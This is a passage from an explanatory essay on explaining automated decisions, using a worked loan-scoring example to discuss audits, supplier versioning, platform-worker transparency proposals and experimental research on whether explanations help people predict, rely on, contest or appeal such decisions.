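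With the loan model, an inspector could take every refusal from the past year, calculate the score from the formula and compare the result with the reasons in the letter. She would find any letter that told someone with a debt of 8 that their debt was above 10. She could also look for true but unhelpful reasons, such as a missed payment when the applicant would have been refused without it. The public could then learn, without seeing the formula, how often the bank's explanations were wrong. For a large neural network, she would need the weights and enough computing power to rerun the cases.

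The inspector must be sure that the bank has given her the model it used. Kroll and colleagues propose that organisations use cryptography to commit to their rules in advance. The bank would compute a digital fingerprint of its model and deposit it before deciding any cases. If it later changed the limit on debt from 10 to 15 and showed the inspector the new file, that file's fingerprint would not match the deposited one. A matching fingerprint would show that the file is the model the bank committed to, but the inspector would still need records of individual decisions to confirm that the bank had applied it.

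Applicants also have to trust the inspectors, and BOSCO's history gives some reason for caution. The transparency council refused to release the code and changed its position on such requests only in later cases. Two courts accepted the government's general warnings about security. Spain's data protection authority did find in 2024 that BOSCO made automated decisions without the safeguards the GDPR requires, according to Boix Palop. That finding concerned people's data rights, not whether the program applied the subsidy rules correctly.

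The Supreme Court's suggested conditions point to an intermediate tier, in which a watchdog independent of the government, such as Civio, could read the code but would have to keep it confidential. If the confidentiality requirement were too strict, Civio might find an error and be unable to show the public the line that caused it.

### Deployers without the evidence

The law may require deployers to explain a system they can't inspect. Jankov and Piernot observe that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. The software company, the cloud provider and the developer of the underlying model may each hold part of that evidence. If a language model looked up documents about an applicant, the deployer's logs may not show which ones.

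Suppose the bank rents its loan model from a supplier and records only the applicant's figures and her score of −2. When she asks for an explanation three months later, the supplier has raised the debt limit for the further deduction from 10 to 15. The bank enters her figures again, and the model returns a score of 4, an approval. The bank can't reproduce the refusal, and any explanation it computes from the new version will explain the score of 4 instead of the −2.

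For proprietary systems, the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires suppliers to deliver every released version to the department, which must keep it safe. The government also retains the right to test these versions, for example in an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outside parties examine them. A bank with the same terms could rerun the old model and find the deduction that led to the refusal.

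A small bank may not have the bargaining power to get such terms, and the developer of a large language model is unlikely to hand over a copy of it. The bank could still ask the supplier to attach a version number to each output, keep old versions running for as long as applicants can bring claims, and answer questions about individual cases within a fixed time. If the supplier refuses, the bank may be unable to explain its own decisions, and it should know this before signing.

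### Proposals for platform workers

Workers who get their jobs through an app also lack this kind of information, but have less power to negotiate for it individually. In March 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, a set of proposals for companies that manage workers through algorithms. It calls for a public register, in plain language, of every algorithm that affects things such as pay, the allocation of work or whether someone keeps their account.

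Each entry would describe the algorithm's purpose and design, its data sources and the importance of each input. A company could label each input's importance as high, medium or low, or publish exact weights. A delivery platform might state that distance has high importance and customer ratings have medium importance when it assigns orders. A courier could learn from this why orders go to colleagues closer to the restaurant, but couldn't check whether the stated importance levels were true.

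The proposals also cover scores that are used to calculate other scores. If the platform listed only a "reliability score" as an input, couriers would not know whether it counted rejected orders, late deliveries or time spent offline. Privacy International wants companies to explain how they calculate such scores and from what data. If an AI system uses patterns that nobody can describe in ordinary words, the company would have to say so and explain how it tests the system for bias. It might also have to publish examples of similar inputs that led to different results.

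A human would check decisions or be able to review them, and the register would state how much authority and training the reviewers have. Privacy International also wants collective agreements to give workers access to meaningful information about the algorithms, in confidence if necessary. A union could then hire an expert to compare the platform's public ratings with the actual weights, which no courier could do alone. In July 2025, Spain's National Court ordered Foundever Spain to inform workers' representatives about the algorithms that organise shifts and breaks.

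## What explanations do for the people who receive them

A courier who looks up how a platform assigns orders, or an applicant who opens the bank's letter, may be unable to use the explanation. Researchers can test whether an explanation helps by giving it to only some people and setting everyone the same task. A useful explanation might help people predict what the system will do, follow its advice only when it is right, get a different result next time, or contest a wrong decision. Many studies instead ask people how much they trust the system, which is easier to measure, but people who trust a bad system more are worse off.

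### Predicting what a system will do

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four early experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a weighted formula, much like the loan model. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the price it predicted. The formula used either two inputs or eight, but both versions predicted the same rounded prices for nearly all the apartments.

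In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict. They also rated their confidence in it 0.25 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-input version as a black box. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely, although most people would have done better to copy the model's prices than to adjust them.

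The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored the odd layout, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who saw only the predicted price. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result.

The later experiments suggest that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the apartments' strange layouts. When participants estimated the prices before they saw the model, those with the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note drew attention to the strange layouts, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. A bank clerk could make the same mistake. If someone typed an income of 400 instead of 40, the refused applicant's score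 would be 200 − 12 − 4 − 6 = 178. A clerk with the formula could check every step of the sum without noticing that the income was wrong, so a warning about unusual figures might help him more than the formula.

These participants were online workers pricing a dozen apartments, so the results may not apply to an auditor who spends a week looking for flaws in a formula. But the experiments do show that people who can predict what a model will do may still fail to notice when it is wrong.

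Post hoc explanations have a weaker record, even at helping people predict a model's outputs. In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested five explanation methods for this purpose and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases, one of which was LIME on tabular data.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

A clerk who decides with a model's help should follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers can combine the two in one measure:

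appropriate reliance = (right advice followed + wrong advice rejected) ÷ all cases

The share of a model's recommendations that people correctly accept or reject can rise because they accept more of them overall. Suppose a model advises a clerk on 100 applications and is right about 80. Without explanations, he follows 60 of the 80 right recommendations and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so he handles 70% correctly. With explanations, he accepts recommendations more readily, following 68 of the right ones and rejecting only 8 of the wrong ones. His score rises to 76%, although he catches fewer of the model's errors.

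*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports one of the more favourable recent results. The researchers presented AI advice either as one combined recommendation or separately for each type of input, with or without a plain-language explanation. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for combined advice and 3.8 points for separate advice, with no measurable loss in people's ability to correct the AI's errors. However, the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so there is little sign that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

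In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations that a language model wrote to persuade people of a prediction increased their reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Their average accuracy did not improve, and they took longer to decide.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), suggest why explanations can undermine their own benefits. They asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help and showed only some of them which features had influenced each recommendation. They counted how often someone abandoned a correct first judgement for a wrong recommendation. The direct effect of the explanations was that people adopted fewer wrong recommendations. But explanations also made the AI seem more competent and led people to hold it more responsible for the result, and both changes were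 associated with adopting more wrong recommendations. The evidence for these indirect effects is weaker than for an ordinary experimental result, because the researchers decided at random who got an explanation but could only measure how much each person trusted the AI, and people who trusted it more may differ from the others in other ways.

The comparison group also affects how useful explanations appear. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of experiments with a total of 4,589 participants. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no help, but only slightly better than people who received the advice alone. A software supplier that reported only the first comparison could credit its explanations with an improvement that came from the advice. Studies with a higher risk of bias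 tended to report larger gains, so even the small average benefit may be an overestimate. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows each participant the prediction and the explanation at different stages to separate their effects. A simpler aid may help people as much as an explanation does. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which explanations did not help people significantly more than the AI's confidence score did.

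### Trust without understanding

Trust tends to be higher when AI systems provide explanations. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, found a positive correlation, though results varied greatly between studies. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that covers 20 papers on explainability, found that explanations increased trust in several studies but not in others, and that some explanations slowed people down or added mental effort.

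Higher trust is useful only if the system deserves it. Afroogh and colleagues define trust as psychological confidence, which can come from familiarity alone, without any checking. They define reliance as practical dependence on a system because its results hold up when someone checks them. A clerk can rely on a model in this sense without understanding it.

People's sense of having understood an explanation is a poor substitute for testing their understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated charts produced by explanation methods, with and without an accompanying text by a language model. With the text, their sense of understanding rose by an average of 0.47 standard deviations of the individual changes, and their trust by 0.39. These are usually considered small to medium effects. People whose sense of understanding grew also tended to trust more. But a fluent text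 could increase both in someone who still could not predict what the model would do next. Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate explanations, and the ratings did not predict which explanations helped.

Medical studies find changes in behaviour much less often than changes in attitude. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies of clinicians working with AI, with or without explanations. Confidence or willingness to use the system rose in 28 of them, while 11 recorded a change in clinicians' behaviour that the reviewers classed as positive. In some of those 11, clinicians accepted more recommendations or overrode fewer, which is an improvement only where the AI was right.

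### Changing the outcome

A loan applicant wants to know what to change and has little interest in predicting the model's other decisions. Counterfactual explanations are meant to give her that information. In 2023 Ulrike Kuhl, André Artelt and Barbara Hammer tested whether people can learn from such explanations, using a game in which players chose plants to feed a herd of imaginary creatures. A model determined how the herd would fare after each choice. Players who were told which choice would have given a better result did better than players who got no explanation.

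The game shows that people can use counterfactuals when they have many attempts and can change their choice with a click. The refused applicant has few attempts. She would have to find €2,000 to bring her debt down to 10, and her income or the bank's rules might change while she saves. A more direct test would randomly assign refused applicants to receive either the usual list of reasons or a counterfactual, then compare how many in each group obtained a loan within a year and kept up the payments. Researchers should also count the people who followed the advice at some cost and were refused again.

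### When explanations reduce appeals

In November 2026 researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin reported that explanations make people less inclined to appeal. According to the ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, they asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. They told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation. The participants answered on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust means confidence that the process is reliable, and affective trust means emotional confidence in it.

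| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers attribute the increase in trust to a stronger sense that the procedure was fair. Feeling respected was the most important part of this and accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says a court that explains its decision signals respect for people's need to understand it.

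Fewer appeals would be a benefit if the people who gave up had no case. An appeal is expensive and means months of worry, and someone who understands why she lost may reasonably decide to stop. But people with a good case may give up too. Suppose 100 people lose in court, 20 of them because of an error. Without explanations, 60 of the 80 who rightly lost would appeal, as would 15 of the 20 who wrongly lost. If explanations cut both numbers by a fifth, the court would have 12 fewer pointless appeals, but three more people would accept a ruling that an appeal might have overturned. Good explanations would lead fewer of the people who rightly lost to appeal, and at least as many of those who wrongly lost.

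The Dublin results cannot show which of these would happen, because the researchers compared kinds of explanation and did not compare sound rulings with mistaken ones. The role of respect is concerning. If people give up an appeal because the court treated them courteously, a courteous but false explanation might deter them just as effectively. The participants also had nothing at stake, whereas a real litigant would have to consider fees and deadlines. Even with an explanation, the participants' average intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of the effects on people whose own cases had gone through an AI-assisted process.

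In *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach studied three kinds of public decision with 4,250 participants. People rated decisions as fairer when they came with reasons, whether a person or a machine had decided, and sufficiently individual reasons closed most of the gap between machine and human decisions. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports earlier experiments on AI judges in which a hearing and an interpretable decision narrowed a similar gap. Both papers measured how fair decisions seemed to people, and a mistaken decision can also seem fair.

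An explanation can also make an appeal easier. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that government agencies use AI to replace standard refusal letters with individual ones that state what evidence the person needs to win an appeal. The bank could write to the refused applicant: "Our records show one missed payment, in March. If this is wrong, send us your bank statement for that month." If the missed payment was a clerical error, this letter would get her the loan. It might not increase her trust in the bank, which refused her because of a mistake.

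### Explanation and justification

An applicant can receive a complete and accurate explanation and still have good reason to object. Suppose the bank took 5 points off her score because she lives in a poor neighbourhood, and told her so. The explanation would be true, but she would not know why her address should count against her.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that people refused credit need a justification more than a technical explanation. By a justification he means a statement of the facts and the applicable legal and contractual provisions, with an argument leading from these to the decision. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and the reasons that support it. Judges, for example, are not expected to describe the brain activity behind their rulings. A judge who consults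 an expert cannot just write that the expert has decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard. He considers weights and formulas useless to consumers, and calls technical explanations "regulatory fiction" because a bank can comply with the law by providing them without helping anyone.

He supports this with research in which lawyers were unsure what to make of texts with passages that an AI had marked as important. This is evidence that the output of explanation methods puzzles people outside the field. It does not show that loan applicants would do better with a justification, because nobody in the research received one.

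A justification for the loan model's further deduction might be that past borrowers with both a missed payment and a debt above 10 defaulted far more often than the separate effects of the two factors would account for. The applicant could argue with this, but not with the figure of −6 alone. She might ask how old the records are, or whether one late payment in ten years should count as much as one last month.

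A justification can also hide the real reason. The model rejected an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 12 because of a missed payment. With a clean payment record, the same applicant would have scored 8 and been approved. But the bank might write that the applicant cannot afford another loan, which sounds prudent and which many people would accept. To discover the real reason, a reader of the letter would need to know the formula, or at least be able to run the model with a different payment record.

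Górski's comparison with judges has the same problem, as he notes that bias and intuition can affect a judge's decision without appearing among the stated reasons. He suggests that language models could write justifications, but calls the results only "seemingly convincing" and acknowledges that such models invent facts. To address this, he would add logical rules that express how the scoring system works. A trustworthy justification would therefore still need an accurate account of the system's logic, even if the applicant never saw that account.

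Afroogh and colleagues also want to move away from explanations, but they propose a different alternative. Instead of explaining a complex system to users after the fact, experts would certify it by testing its predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. For a loan model, this would mean comparing its predictions with what borrowers later repaid. However, the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so this check is least informative about the applicants with most reason to complain. A model could also predict defaults accurately and still penalise poor neighbourhoods. The paper's criticism concerns post hoc explanations of complex models, so it does not apply to the loan formula, which people can read. It also cites Robert Hoffman's analysis of 34 explainable systems, which found that interactive explanations helped users most but that few systems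 offered them.

### Planning ahead and holding institutions to account

In *The Right to Explanation*, published in the *Journal of Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after their own interests in dealings with institutions that have power over them. People cannot plan their lives around rules they do not know, and they cannot hold an institution to account for a mistake or an unfair rule if they don't know what it did. She concludes that institutions owe people both an explanation of the rules that produced a decision and a justification for having those rules.

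If the loan applicant knows the rule about debts above 10, she can pay off 2 before she applies. If she also knows the bank's reason for the rule, she can judge whether to accept the refusal, complain to the bank or ask a regulator to look at the rule. On this view, an explanation can be worth having even if it doesn't increase trust. One that convinced her the bank had treated her unfairly could serve her better than one that reassured her.

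The experiments raise a difficulty for Vredenburgh, because many people gain little from the explanations they get, and a right to explanations they can't use would not protect their interests. Others can use the explanations on their behalf, which partly answers the difficulty. A consumer group with an expert could compare thousands of a bank's refusal letters and press it to drop a rule, which would help even applicants who never opened theirs. But each applicant has to decide for herself whether to pay off a debt now or keep the money for the rent, so the bank has to give her an explanation she can follow.
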